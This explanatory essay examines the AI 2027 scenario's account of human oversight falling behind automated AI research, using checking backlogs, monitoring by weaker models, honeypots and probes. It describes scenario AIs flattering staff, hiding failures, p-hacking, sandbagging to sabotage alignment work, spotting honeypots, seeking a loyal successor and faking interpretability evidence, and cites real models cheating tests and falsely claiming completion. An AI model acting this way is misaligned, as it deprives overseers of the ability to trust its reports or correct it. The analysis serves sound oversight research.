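### Amdahl's law and the authors' reply

Kokotajlo and Lifland had heard several people object that some parts of research, such as collecting data from human beings, can't go any faster. The objectors argued that if a task takes 10 per cent of researchers' time and automation doesn't shorten it, research as a whole can never go more than ten times faster. This is an application of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share f of the time can't shrink and everything else goes s times faster, the whole process goes 1/(f + (1 − f)/s) times faster. With f at 0.1, the overall speed-up is 7.7 when s is 30, and it approaches 10 as s grows.

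The authors reply that the limit applies only if the work stays the same. They imagine an AI that is extremely good at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out, and carrying them out takes half of the researchers' time. Under Amdahl's law, research could go at most twice as fast. But if each experiment the AI chose were several times as valuable as one people would have chosen, progress could more than double even if experiments were carried out no faster. In general, experiments that are N times as valuable multiply progress by N. The authors also expect AI-generated data to replace much of the human data.

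A related objection is that a fixed supply of chips will hold research back. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander accepts that this is partly right but argues that intelligence can still speed research up in many small ways. Faster thinking should help even if extra researchers don't, and the researchers the team surveyed mostly expected to work somewhat faster with AI help and the same chips. Alexander expects these small gains to compound until they produce superintelligence in about a year. Outside critics have since argued that the shortage of chips would matter much more than Alexander allows.

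The reply to Amdahl's law is logically sound, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on research taste. If a tenth of the research process can't be shortened, a multiplier of 50 is possible only if the experiments become at least five times as valuable. The survey of eight people put the difference in taste between a median researcher and the best one at a factor of 3.25. Lifland told Filan in 2026 that how quickly AI systems gain research taste as they become more capable was probably the most important number for a fast takeoff, and that nobody had publicly studied it.

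## Early 2026 to April 2027 in the scenario: checking falls behind

In the scenario, OpenBrain's researchers do most of their own work in early 2026, with Agent-1 as an assistant. By April 2027 they manage AI workers and check the output, which arrives faster than they can check it.

### From using an assistant to managing teams

*AI 2027* compares Agent-1 to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. It can program in almost every language and solves clearly specified coding problems very quickly, but it is bad at tasks with many steps, even simple ones such as playing an unfamiliar video game. People get around this by splitting a day's work into smaller pieces. A researcher who gives Agent-1 a small, clear task usually knows what a good answer looks like and can check it before going on.

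In January 2027, Agent-2 in effect turns every researcher into the manager of a team of AIs. The researcher sets a goal and gets back a finished experiment, so more can go wrong unseen in between. OpenBrain also retrains Agent-2 every day, so a test the model passes on Monday is weaker evidence about the version in use on Friday.

Few people can check Agent-2, because OpenBrain keeps the model in-house. The only people who know everything it can do are about 200 employees, 50 government officials and some Chinese spies. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, 140 of the employees work on making models more capable, 25 on security, monitoring and control, 15 on preparing for dangerous capabilities, and 10 on alignment, while the other 10 are executives. According to another footnote, safety researchers had worried for years that faster research inside companies would make it harder for people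 to keep up. OpenBrain cites the same danger as a reason not to inform the public, so outside experts can't help check the model.

From March 2027, the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times, or of 1.5 million at normal speed. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of a superhuman coder, the factor of 30 refers to how quickly it finishes tasks, not necessarily how fast it thinks. Task speed matters more to the people checking the work, because it determines how often finished code reaches them.

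OpenBrain keeps its human engineers because they still have skills, such as research taste, that help in managing the AI teams. But if the 35 people who worked on security, monitoring, control and alignment in January were still the only specialists overseeing the models, each would be responsible for the equivalent of about 43,000 top coders.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, one researcher's response to the scenario from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, disputes that AI would have fully automated coding by March 2027. The essay does not speak for the whole institute. Much of coding consists of telling a machine what you want, and the essay predicts that this part of the job would change rather than disappear. Engineers would still use formal languages to specify tests, and they would still review a lot of code directly instead of asking an AI what it does.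 People would therefore be more involved in the work than they are in the scenario, but the time spent reviewing code would limit how much of Agent-3's output OpenBrain could use.

### A day of work, several days of checking

In April 2027, OpenBrain's safety team tries to align Agent-3. The model is better at machine learning than most people and works much faster. People need several days to check what it does in one day.

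*AI 2027* does not specify whether this means the work of one copy or of all 200,000, or how many people do the checking. Suppose one person needs three days to check a day's work by one copy. A copy that runs all day at 30 times human speed does 720 hours of thinking, or 90 eight-hour working days. Checking the work would then take a thirtieth of the time a person would need to do it, which fits Leike's argument that research is easier to evaluate than to produce. But the checker would still fall two days further behind every day. To keep up with all the copies, OpenBrain would need 600,000 people. In 2026 its security is typical of a company with about 3,000 employees. If it had that many and they all worked full-time on checking, they could cover 0.5% of the work.

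A less demanding reading of the claim is that the whole checking staff, with all their tools, need several days to check one day's output from the whole AI workforce. If they need k days, then n days of output take nk days to check, so after n days the staff still have n(k − 1) days of checking left. With k = 3, after a 30-day month they have checked the first 10 days of output and need another 60 days to check the other 20.

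| Days needed to check one day's output (k) | Checking left after 30 days | Output still unchecked | Output checked so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 days | 15 days | Days 1 to 15 |
| 3 | 60 days | 20 days | Days 1 to 10 |
| 5 | 120 days | 24 days | Days 1 to 6 |

With k = 3, staff may not find a mistake that Agent-3 makes on day 10 until day 30. With a progress multiplier of 4, OpenBrain makes 80 days' worth of algorithmic progress in those 20 days, and some of it may depend on the mistake. The delay keeps growing, and after 90 days the staff are 60 days behind. If Agent-3 became twice as productive while people checked no faster, k would rise to 6, and the backlog after a month would take 150 days to check instead of 60.

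OpenBrain could clear the backlog by tripling the number of checkers, but few people understand machine learning well enough to follow Agent-3. It could also make Agent-3 wait until people had checked each day's work, which would cut its output to a third. If research slowed in proportion, the multiplier would fall from 4 to about 1.3, well below the 3 that OpenBrain already had with Agent-2. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because OpenBrain has so many AI coders that adding or removing some makes little difference. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 running at full speed and gives most of the checking to other AIs.

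### How much there is to read

The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 would produce about 6.9 trillion tokens a day, which is another measure of the checking problem. Dean equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words a second, so each copy, at 30 times human speed, would produce about 300 words a second, or 400 tokens at three-quarters of a word per token. Dean's projection for early 2027, which has 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, gives about 6 trillion tokens a day, so the total depends little on whether the company uses its chips to run more copies or faster ones.

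A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, or 160,000 tokens. A thousand people could read 160 million tokens a day, about 0.002 per cent of the total. Reading everything would take about 43 million people.

This overstates the problem, because most tokens never need reading. Models produce much more reasoning than finished output. Dean uses a ratio of eight to one in an estimate of how OpenAI's staff used models in 2024. If the same ratio held for Agent-3, its finished output would be about 770 billion tokens a day, and a thousand people could read 0.02 per cent of it. They couldn't read the reasoning anyway, because Agent-3 does it in neuralese. Much of the finished output, such as failed attempts, routine logs, and code that another copy replaces an hour later, would be of no lasting interest. Human managers don't read everything their staff write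 either. They look at summaries and test results, and examine the details when something seems wrong.

People can read ordinary prose at 250 words a minute, but they would check unfamiliar code or a difficult calculation far more slowly. Even at that speed, a thousand people could keep up only if no more than one token in about 43,000 needed their attention. That may well be true, but they would still need a way to find those tokens. Only another AI could search this much text, so human oversight depends on how well that AI chooses what to show people.

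### How OpenBrain monitors Agent-3

OpenBrain's staff read a small minority of Agent-3's output themselves. If they choose it at random, they can estimate well how often common faults occur. The chance of finding a fault at least once in m samples is 1 − (1 − p)^m, where p is the share of outputs that have the fault. A 95 per cent chance requires about 300 samples if the fault is in one output in a hundred, and about three million if it is in one in a million. Random sampling would therefore reveal habitual carelessness but would probably miss a rare act of sabotage. Sampling also works only if the reader recognises the fault.

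Agent-2 and other weaker models monitor much more of the output. If Agent-3 were obviously writing backdoors (hidden ways past a system's security) into code so that it could escape, the weaker models would notice. As a very rough rule, Dean assumes that a model costing a tenth as much to run would check about half of the text going into and out of the company's AIs. By this rule, monitoring would need about 1.3 per cent of OpenBrain's computing power in early 2027, though Dean's table allows 3 per cent, half as much as OpenBrain uses to run its AI researchers. OpenBrain can afford to monitor this much text because it uses a cheaper model, which will usually understand less of what it reads.

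*AI 2027* acknowledges that using Agent-2 to monitor Agent-3 keeps the human monitors' workload manageable but widens the gap in ability between supervisor and model. Agent-2 can follow a lot of ordinary code, but its research taste is below that of most OpenBrain scientists, and some of Agent-3's experiments involve calculations too complex for it to follow. A good human researcher might notice a problem that Agent-2 misses, but people mostly see what Agent-2 flags. Agent-2 also tends to tell people what they want to hear and to repeat the company's official position, which makes it less likely to report that the company's methods aren't working.

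Agent-2 can check some work that it doesn't understand by comparing Agent-3's answers with one another. It asks Agent-3 to run an experiment, wipes Agent-3's memory, and then asks again, presenting the experiment as an intellectual puzzle with no wider purpose. If the results differ, Agent-2 reports this to a person. It can also ask Agent-3 to evaluate the same plan twice, describing it first as OpenBrain's and then as a competitor's. Agent-2 only has to notice that two answers differ, which is much easier than working out the right one.

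If Agent-3 gives dishonest answers only when it thinks something is at stake, this method has a good chance of exposing them. But if it has the same blind spot both times, or exaggerates its results out of habit, the two answers may match and still be wrong. The method can also raise false alarms, because an honest model may make a mistake on only one of the two attempts. Somebody then has to investigate, and people need days to follow work like this.

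The safety team has other tools that don't rely on reading the output. It trains probes to check the model's internal activity for patterns resembling known examples of bad behaviour, such as plotting against people or trying to gain power. It also sets up honeypots, staged situations that tempt the model to misbehave. In one, the employee who monitors Agent-3 has supposedly gone on sick leave, and in another, an activist offers to move Agent-3 to an unmonitored computer. If researchers don't like what Agent-3 does, they can adjust it, erase its memory and try the same situation again the next day. OpenBrain removes specific mentions of honeypots from the training data, but the AIs are smart enough to guess that researchers may be using them.

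The team tests its methods by creating models that are hostile to people and trying to correct them. The worst of these behave well throughout training and testing, then very differently once in use. If Agent-3 were hostile, OpenBrain's tests might well give the same results as they do now, though this doesn't show that it is.

### Why work that only looks good can pass

According to *AI 2027*, Agent-3 in April 2027 tries to impress OpenBrain whether or not its work is sound, but it isn't plotting against the company. It tells white lies to flatter people, hides evidence of failure, and sometimes uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. Before its honesty training, it sometimes invents data.

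In one kind of training exercise, OpenBrain gives a thousand copies of Agent-3 some chips and a set of research challenges, and the copies score higher the more impressive their progress is. As in Cotra's story of Alex, this training favours a misleading result whenever it looks better to the judge than a sound one. OpenBrain also relies on AI models to judge work that has no clear right answer. If a monitor has the same weaknesses as the judges that Agent-3 learned to satisfy, it will tend to approve the same misleading work.

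One of the statistical tricks is p-hacking, which means analysing data in many ways and reporting whichever result looks significant. Suppose a new training method has no effect, and Agent-3 tests it in 20 independent ways, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one test will seem to show an improvement. If Agent-3 reports only that test, every number in the report may be correct, and a reviewer won't find the problem unless they learn about the other 19. Asking a second copy of Agent-3 may not help, since it could find the same result in the same data and report that too.

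Code is easier to check than research, but Kokotajlo and Lifland say it is hard to get reliable answers about some coding tasks too, such as writing secure code that faithfully carries out what a scientist wants. The MIRI essay expects engineers to keep specifying tests, which would help because people could read the tests instead of all the code. The tests would still miss faults that nobody had thought to check for.

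As honesty training continues, OpenBrain's researchers catch Agent-3 being dishonest less often. They can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying, because the number of cases they find depends on both how many there are and what share they catch. Suppose there are 100 cases in 10,000 tasks and the researchers catch 50. If they later catch only 10, there may now be 20 cases, of which they still catch half, or there may still be 100, of which they catch a tenth. To tell which, they would need another way to learn the true number of cases.

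OpenBrain can easily tell honest answers from dishonest ones on well-defined machine-learning tasks, and Agent-3 passes the company's honesty tests there. On more philosophical questions, Agent-3 still tells people what they want to hear. When staff ask about the AI race, it replies that there are serious theoretical concerns about whether current methods will work for superintelligence, but that the methods seem to be working well so far. OpenBrain has no way to check this answer, even though this is the question on which it most needs an honest one.

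OpenBrain gives the model the benefit of the doubt because its methods seem to work well enough, and it expects anyone who disagrees to prove otherwise. Staff correct bad behaviour when they notice it, but they can't tell whether they have fixed the cause or only the symptom. Dean expects the leading company to devote 3 per cent of its internal computing work to alignment in 2027, down from 5 per cent in 2024.

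The MIRI essay doubts the scenario's timing, because it expects companies to still be in the early stages of training a model like Agent-3 in April 2027. But it agrees that they would try to align their models only after building them. It also predicts that by August, models of this level will have lied to their operators, fallen for honeypots and tried to escape from their data centres, and that almost nobody except alignment researchers will care. If so, better checks would help less than the scenario implies, because companies would already be ignoring clear warnings.

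The safety team plans to align Agent-3 with the Spec (the company's written goals and rules for its models), verify that this has worked, and then use Agent-3 to help align the next model. The first step succeeds only partly. The second is inconclusive, because Agent-3's behaviour fits both a model that has absorbed the Spec properly and one that is waiting for a chance to act differently. Most staff who know about the model assume that it has absorbed the Spec, and OpenBrain goes ahead with the third step.

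## June 2027 in the scenario: a company of AIs inside the company

By June 2027, OpenBrain's AI workforce runs largely by itself. *AI 2027* compares it to a giant corporation inside OpenBrain, with its own subdivisions and managers. The progress multiplier is now 10. Human researchers give high-level feedback and help with a few tasks, but they spend most of their time trying to keep up with what the AIs produce.

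### How the AI workforce operates

OpenBrain uses 6 per cent of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, which write, test and release code on their own. It uses another 25 per cent for experiments. Dean expects the share for experiments in that quarter to be slightly lower, at 21 per cent, and the company's total computing power to equal 9 million H100 chips. With that total and the scenario's shares, OpenBrain has about two chips to run each copy and nine for each copy's experiments.

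By Dean's rough figures, OpenAI had 10,000 chips for experiments and 1,000 employees in 2024, or about ten chips per employee. An AI worker in June 2027 has nearly as many chips as a human employee had then. But if it still thinks 30 times as fast as a person, as it did in March, it has only about a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought. This shortage favours small experiments, and the copies run huge numbers of them every day.

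Agent-3 also makes decisions a manager would normally make. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, it judges how important and difficult each task is and decides how much effort to spend on it. It can think for longer, plan further ahead, make several attempts and keep the best, or start more copies of itself. This way of working is new in 2027. Large organisations of Agent-2 copies were not very effective, so OpenBrain trained Agent-3 to coordinate on a large scale.

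The AIs report their results up the chain to people. The scenario doesn't specify how many levels the chain has, but if each manager had ten subordinates, there would be four levels of AI managers, with about 25 at the top reporting to people. If each level left out a fifth of the bad news it received, people would hear 41 per cent of the bad news (0.8 to the power of 4). Human companies have this problem too, but Agent-3's tendency to present its work in the best light could affect every level at once.

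### What the staff do now

Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute anything useful, and many sit at their screens and watch the models' performance improve. In July the company releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3 that is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee.

Others don't realise that they have stopped being useful, and they slow the research by micromanaging their AI teams. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person loses the equivalent of 30 hours of human work for every hour it waits for approval. AI 2027 counts this delay as harm, but a careful overseer might also insist on seeing each step before it goes ahead. The delay would be worth it if the managers could recognise a bad step, though few of them can.

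The best human researchers no longer write code, but they still contribute research taste and planning ability that the models have found hard to learn. Many of their ideas are useless, though, because they know less than the AIs. When they propose an experiment, the AIs often reply immediately with a report that they tested the idea in depth three weeks ago and found it unpromising. With a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain has made 30 weeks' worth of ordinary progress since that test, so the researcher is about seven months behind.

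AI 2027 describes these researchers as working longer and longer hours and waking up each morning to another week's worth of progress. That pace is slightly faster than the table shows for June.

| Time away | Progress at a multiplier of 5 | At 10 (June) | At 25 (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.7 days | 3.3 days | 8.3 days |
| 16 hours | 3.3 days | 6.7 days | 16.7 days |
| 24 hours | 5 days | 10 days | 25 days |

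AI 2027 describes researchers in June 2027 going to bed each night and waking to another week's worth of progress. At June's pace, that much progress takes about 17 hours, so the description fits August better, when eight hours is enough. But the researchers do struggle to keep up in June, since each full day brings ten days' worth of progress. They work in shifts around the clock, and they are burning themselves out because they expect these to be the last months in which their work matters.

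### Useful to research, but not in control of it

People still matter a good deal to the research. Removing them completely would slow OpenBrain by 50 per cent, cutting the multiplier from 10 to 5. Without AI, the multiplier would be 1 by definition, so the staff alone would make one week of ordinary progress each week. Working with the AIs, they add five weeks' worth, because each good suggestion directs so much AI labour. The scenario gives no calculation for the 50 per cent, so it is best read as a rough judgement that human taste still matters. The figure already allows for the harm done by the micromanagers.

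This gives the best researchers some power. In August, DeepCent's multiplier is 10 and OpenBrain's is 25, so OpenBrain would be only slightly faster than its rival if it lost half its speed. A walkout by a small group might be a serious threat. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that when progress is this fast, safety depends on the company's leaders, the skill of its alignment team, and how strongly ordinary employees object if the company acts irresponsibly.

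Most employees have little bargaining power once the AIs do their jobs. In May, new security rules lead OpenBrain to sideline or fire some staff, including people sympathetic to AI safety, who it fears might become whistleblowers. It can do without them because so much of the work is automated. Power therefore shifts towards the executives, who control the chips, and the few researchers whose judgment the company still needs. The AIs have no formal authority, but they choose how to do most of the work and what to report.

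People can keep the right to decide while understanding less about what they are deciding. *Atria Dawn* (2026), an account of a real AI project that relied heavily on agents, reports that people made the final choice in 93.4 per cent of decisions about goals or scope and 85.5 per cent of those about methods and parameters. Over four weeks, however, the daily median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11 to 28.5. Each decision came to depend on more work than one person could inspect. OpenBrain's researchers face a more extreme version of this problem.

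Overseeing research also takes different abilities from contributing to it, and the 50 per cent figure measures only contributions. A researcher who has one good idea in ten can be very valuable, because the AIs can quickly discard the other nine. An overseer who notices one serious problem in ten misses nine others, any of which could be the one that matters. A researcher can improve one project without knowing anything about the rest, but an overseer has to know where to look across all of them.

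When a report rejects a researcher's idea, the researcher can use it simply by moving on to another idea. To oversee the work, somebody would have to check whether the earlier experiment behind the rejection was sound, which takes people days. If Agent-3 wrongly dismissed a promising safety method, a busy researcher might never find out. OpenBrain could rerun a random sample of rejected experiments, but it would need people who could judge whether the new version was a fair test.

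AI labour also helps less with safety research than with making models more capable. Agent-3 is worse at alignment research because OpenBrain gave it far less training in it, and because success there is harder to measure. Its copies can quickly code the safety team's experiments, but the team can't trust them to tell a good solution from one that merely looks good. AI 2027 estimates that in October about ten human alignment researchers have access to the company's most secret work, and that their own judgement is the bottleneck.

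*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes separate measures of research performance and oversight. One compares teams of people and AIs with teams of only people or only AIs, which is how a company might test the scenario's 50 per cent figure. Another measures whether a company can catch attempts to subvert its research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes how a company could test this by directing an AI to sabotage experiments and checking whether its usual oversight notices. OpenBrain could do well on the first measure while often failing to catch sabotage.

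### Growing trust in AI advice

Over the next few months, OpenBrain also uses Agent-3 to make strategic decisions. Agent-3 suggests how to allocate resources and manage the company's relationship with the government. Staff are sceptical at first, but they defer to it more as it builds a strong record on short-term decisions. The scenario describes a similar change among consumers, who at first won't let AI agents buy things without asking but gradually allow small purchases as the agents prove reliable.

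If Agent-3 recommends moving chips from one project to another, OpenBrain may see within days whether the move helped. Suppose Agent-3 makes 60 independent recommendations like this and all turn out well. If it were wrong 5 per cent of the time, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of such a record, so staff have good reason to trust it on similar decisions. But they can't apply this result to decisions such as how much to tell the government or whether to slow the research down, because their effects may take months to appear and nobody will see what would have happened otherwise.

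AI 2027 says that Agent-3 is honest about things its training could check but flatters people elsewhere, which makes it less helpful with decisions whose effects are hard to evaluate. It is more like an adviser who gives good advice when the results will soon be visible, and otherwise recommends whatever the company's leaders already prefer, than one who gives good advice about everything. Both advisers would do equally well on short-term decisions, so even a thousand short-term successes would not help OpenBrain tell which kind it had.

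The record still has some value because it shows that Agent-3 is competent, and the same knowledge of the company should help with longer-term decisions. Human boards also rely on executives' records when they can't judge a strategy themselves. But a board may have decades of an executive's decisions to examine, whereas Agent-3 has existed only since March. If a decision made in June takes six months to show its effects, OpenBrain can't judge it until December. By then, even if the multiplier stayed at 10, the company would have made five years' worth of algorithmic progress, and in the scenario it has long since moved on to newer models.

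Flattering advice can also make leaders overconfident. If they propose a plan and Agent-3 agrees, they may treat its agreement as a second opinion, even though it would have agreed with a different plan. At this stage Agent-3 has no secret strategy, so the main danger is that it confirms the company's existing mistakes. *Atria Dawn* warns that people may eventually become reviewers "who can only say 'yes'".

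### One agent or hundreds of thousands?

As the AIs take over more of the work, people stop distinguishing between copies. By September they say "Agent-4 did this" and mean the whole collective. This is convenient because nobody can follow hundreds of thousands of workers, and people already talk about companies this way. AI 2027 adopts the same language, arguing that Agent-4's copies are much more alike than the members of any human organisation and have far fewer factions. The copies don't mind when OpenBrain shuts them down, because this happens constantly in ordinary research and resisting would disrupt the work. But the collective does try to preserve itself and gain influence, as human organisations do.

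Treating the copies as one makes sense for assessing their faults. They share the same weights, so if one exaggerates its results, the others probably will in similar circumstances. It makes less sense for investigating what went wrong, because "Agent-4 did this" does not identify which copy changed the code, what its instructions were, or which other copies knew.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as one AI individual. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses David Chalmers's view that the individual is a thread, a series of running instances that continue the same conversation in turn. Chalmers rejects the idea that the individual is the model, partly because a model, unlike an instance, doesn't change during a conversation. On the thread view, OpenBrain has at least as many AI individuals as it has separate threads. But in the scenario, AIs that do the same type of job can share long-term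 memories, which makes the boundaries between threads less clear.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) suggests a more practical test for legal purposes, which is to count AI agents by finding stable units with coherent goals. It focuses on goals because a penalty can deter an agent only if it affects that agent's goals. Copies of one model might share a goal or have competing ones, so shared weights don't show whether the copies are one agent or many. For OpenBrain, the question is whether the copies would work towards the same end when their immediate tasks conflicted.

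Their indifference to shutdown doesn't answer this question. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) explains that a model that identifies with its weights or its goal can continue to exist in other copies when one copy ends, unlike a model that identifies with a single running instance. The paper describes a test in which a maintainer proposes to shut down a deployment and give its work either to an identical copy or to an unrelated model. A model might accept the identical copy but resist the unrelated one. Agent-4's copies could likewise accept being replaced by one another but not by a safer model.

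Experiments with current models give little reason to assume that copies will cooperate automatically. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on a one-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. With no information about the other player, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the models were told that the other player was 100 per cent similar to them, six always cooperated, but GPT 5.4 mini still always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 also never cooperated at 100 per cent similarity, although it did so 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, its highest rate.

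Cooperation was also harder with more than two players. Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how much players could lose by failing to agree on the best common strategy. If each player expects every other player to copy a change of strategy with probability b, the loss in a game of n players is at most 1 − b^(n−1) of the range of possible payoffs. With b at 0.99, that is 1 per cent for two players but 63 per cent for 101, so the guarantee is weak in large groups even when the players are very similar. The actual loss may be much smaller, and they show that in some games there need be none. They also point out that agents are rarely exact copies in practice, because their instructions and set-up differ. The same is true of OpenBrain's workers, which have different tasks and managers.

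Other studies found similar problems. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models with stronger reasoning cooperated less in games where each player could contribute to a common fund or just benefit from what others put in. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of ten agents tried to reach a target number without seeing one another's guesses. They often overshot the target, then overcorrected and undershot it, because they failed to take on different roles. This problem may be worse among identical agents, since they tend to react to the same feedback in the same way.

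These results don't rule out a united Agent-4. The players in these games had separate rewards or couldn't communicate, whereas OpenBrain trains its copies together on shared tasks and lets them talk to one another. Such training could produce much better cooperation. But conflict is still possible, because AI 2027 says that medium-sized subdivisions of the collective also try to preserve themselves and gain resources. With too few chips for experiments, one subdivision's gain would often be another's loss, which is a common cause of factions in human organisations.

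It is therefore reasonable to assume that the copies share faults, but whether they share a plan needs separate evidence. This matters for oversight because one of OpenBrain's checks compares Agent-3's answers to a repeated question, which works only if the first answer can't influence the second. Sharing more memories helps the copies work as a company but makes it harder to get two independent answers from them.

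## September 2027 in the scenario: research that people can no longer judge

In September 2027 OpenBrain starts using Agent-4. A single copy, running at human speed, is better at AI research than any human. Earlier models needed far more data and computing power than a person to learn the same skill. Agent-3's copies find methods that narrow this gap, which leads to Agent-4, a model that needs only about 4,000 times as much computation as a human brain. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, the full-size version takes around three weeks to train on a large part of the company's chips.

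Until September 2027, OpenBrain struggled to check Agent-3's work mainly because there was so much of it. People needed days to review one day of its work, but a good researcher who took that time had a fair chance of telling whether it was sound. More reviewers or a slower pace would have helped, but neither is enough once reviewers can't tell good work from bad.

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows why. Suppose 101 reviewers vote independently on whether a line of research is sound. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each is only guessing, the majority does no better than a coin toss, however many reviewers there are. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, because the research looks better than it is, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

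### Taste, explanations and results

People who assess research they didn't do can use their own research taste, the researcher's explanation, or the results. By September, Agent-4 has better taste than anyone at OpenBrain, so when a scientist disagrees with it about which experiment to run, the scientist is usually wrong. If Agent-4 is right in nine disagreements out of ten, a manager who always defers to it will make fewer mistakes than one who overrules it. But that manager will also approve the one proposal in ten that is wrong, with no way to tell which one it is.

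A reviewer can often make up for a lack of skill by asking questions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), describes a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent. Detail and consistency are good evidence only because most people would struggle to invent such a story. If the suspect were superintelligent, they would be much weaker evidence.

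In the race ending, when staff ask Agent-4 to explain its research, it pretends the work is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing explanations. Some of the work really is too complicated, so staff can't treat a confusing explanation as a sign of dishonesty. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026), an account of AI agents that design algorithms, reports a milder problem with real models. When a model's proof-like argument contains an error, readers often can't tell whether the model made an honest mistake or was trying to look correct.

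Results are harder to fake. If Agent-4 claims that a new method trains the same model with half the computing power, OpenBrain can test the method. But the value of other research may take months to show, and until then people have to judge it by how promising it looks. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a study by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated ideas lost more of their apparent quality than human ideas did when people carried them out.

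Agent-4 secretly wants to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the Spec. The research is much the same whichever loyalty is intended, so Agent-4 can do most of it openly. Staff could confirm that every experiment worked and still not know whose goals Agent-5 would serve.

### What the training rewards

Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and is then trained much further. Most of this training rewards success at long, difficult tasks, and a small part aims to make the model honest. As with Agent-3, graders can reward honesty only where they can find out the truth. If they ask whether a safety method will still work on a far more capable model, they score the answer on how careful and candid it sounds, whether or not the model believes it.

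*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on human approval concentrates a model's errors among those that reviewers miss. Suppose a model makes 50 errors that reviewers notice and 50 that they miss, and training removes the first 50. The work is better, but the reviewers now find no errors and may conclude that there are none.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also cite figures for two real models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and in 29 per cent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. The testers could recognise this behaviour because they knew the tasks had no solution. They would not have that advantage on a research problem that nobody has solved.

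*AI 2027* also supposes that training gives Agent-4 aims that conflict with OpenBrain's. Agent-4 likes succeeding at tasks and advancing AI, and it treats other rules much as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations. *AI 2027* presents this as one specific hypothesis and says that researchers have no consensus on what goals such systems would have. It also considers it quite plausible that Agent-4 would care about people to some extent. Agent-4's hostility is therefore a premise of the story rather than a consequence of people's inability to judge the research.

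### How Agent-3 fails as an overseer

OpenBrain relies on Agent-3 to judge what its staff can't. Copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 watch Agent-4 during training and grade its performance and conduct. Because OpenBrain uses these grades to train Agent-4, the model gets a lot of practice at producing work that Agent-3 approves of, and by September it has a clear sense of how to look good to Agent-3.

Agent-3 can't get around this by reading Agent-4's reasoning, because Agent-4's neuralese is as alien to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people. Agent-3 still reviews every line of code, but more monitors wouldn't help much because they would have the same trouble understanding what they read.

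Agent-3 also tests Agent-4 with honeypots, but these are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well. Agent-3 has absorbed the company's optimism in training and doesn't think carefully about whether people are getting an accurate picture, though it isn't trying to mislead anyone.

Real models have shown a similar weakness as judges of research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes SoundnessBench, a test that uses 1,099 research proposals and human reviewers' scores for their soundness. The proposals are based on submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Twelve leading models were generally too optimistic about them.

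The remaining hope is that Agent-4 can oversee itself. The copies' goals gradually change as training continues, so this fails too, and nobody notices. In two months the collective goes through about ten years of its own history, long enough for new ideas to spread among the copies and change. AI 2027 acknowledges that a more careful arrangement might have worked.

### How OpenBrain still finds signs of misconduct

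Agent-3 finds evidence against Agent-4, partly by adding random noise to some copies of Agent-4. Noise normally makes a model worse, but these copies do better on some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Agent-4 had expected this test and had underperformed on a few unrelated tasks so that the alignment tasks wouldn't stand out. But it guessed wrong about which tasks would be used for comparison.

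Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also show that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover. Its alignment research requires it to, but it sometimes does so during unrelated work too.

These methods don't require anyone to understand Agent-4's research. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still look into its authors' reputations and its peer review. Similarly, OpenBrain can learn something about Agent-4's intentions even when it can't judge the output.

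The evidence is hard to act on, though, because probes raise false alarms. If a probe wrongly flagged one check in 1,000, checking each of the 300,000 copies once a day would produce about 300 false alarms a day. Each anomaly could also have an innocent explanation, since AI systems often behave in ways nobody can explain. The alignment researchers still find the pattern worrying enough to write a memo, which leads to the vote on Agent-4 in October.

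AI 2027 considers it very plausible that a model this capable would have escaped detection. By November in the race ending, Agent-5 is producing false evidence about itself. It builds a tool for reading a model's thoughts that is accurate in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

### The comparison with a board of directors

*AI 2027* compares OpenBrain's staff in September to the company's board of directors. Directors rarely know the work as well as the managers do. They meet a few times a year, read summaries that the managers prepare, and ask questions. Many companies do well under such boards.

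But a real board can ask other people who understand the work, such as auditors or a retired executive from a rival company, whether a plan makes sense. OpenBrain has nobody comparable to ask about Agent-4's research, because the best human researchers are less skilled than Agent-4, the older models can't follow its work, and rival companies are at least two months behind. A board can also replace a chief executive with somebody about as able. If OpenBrain replaced Agent-4 with Agent-3, its progress multiplier would fall from 50 to about 25.

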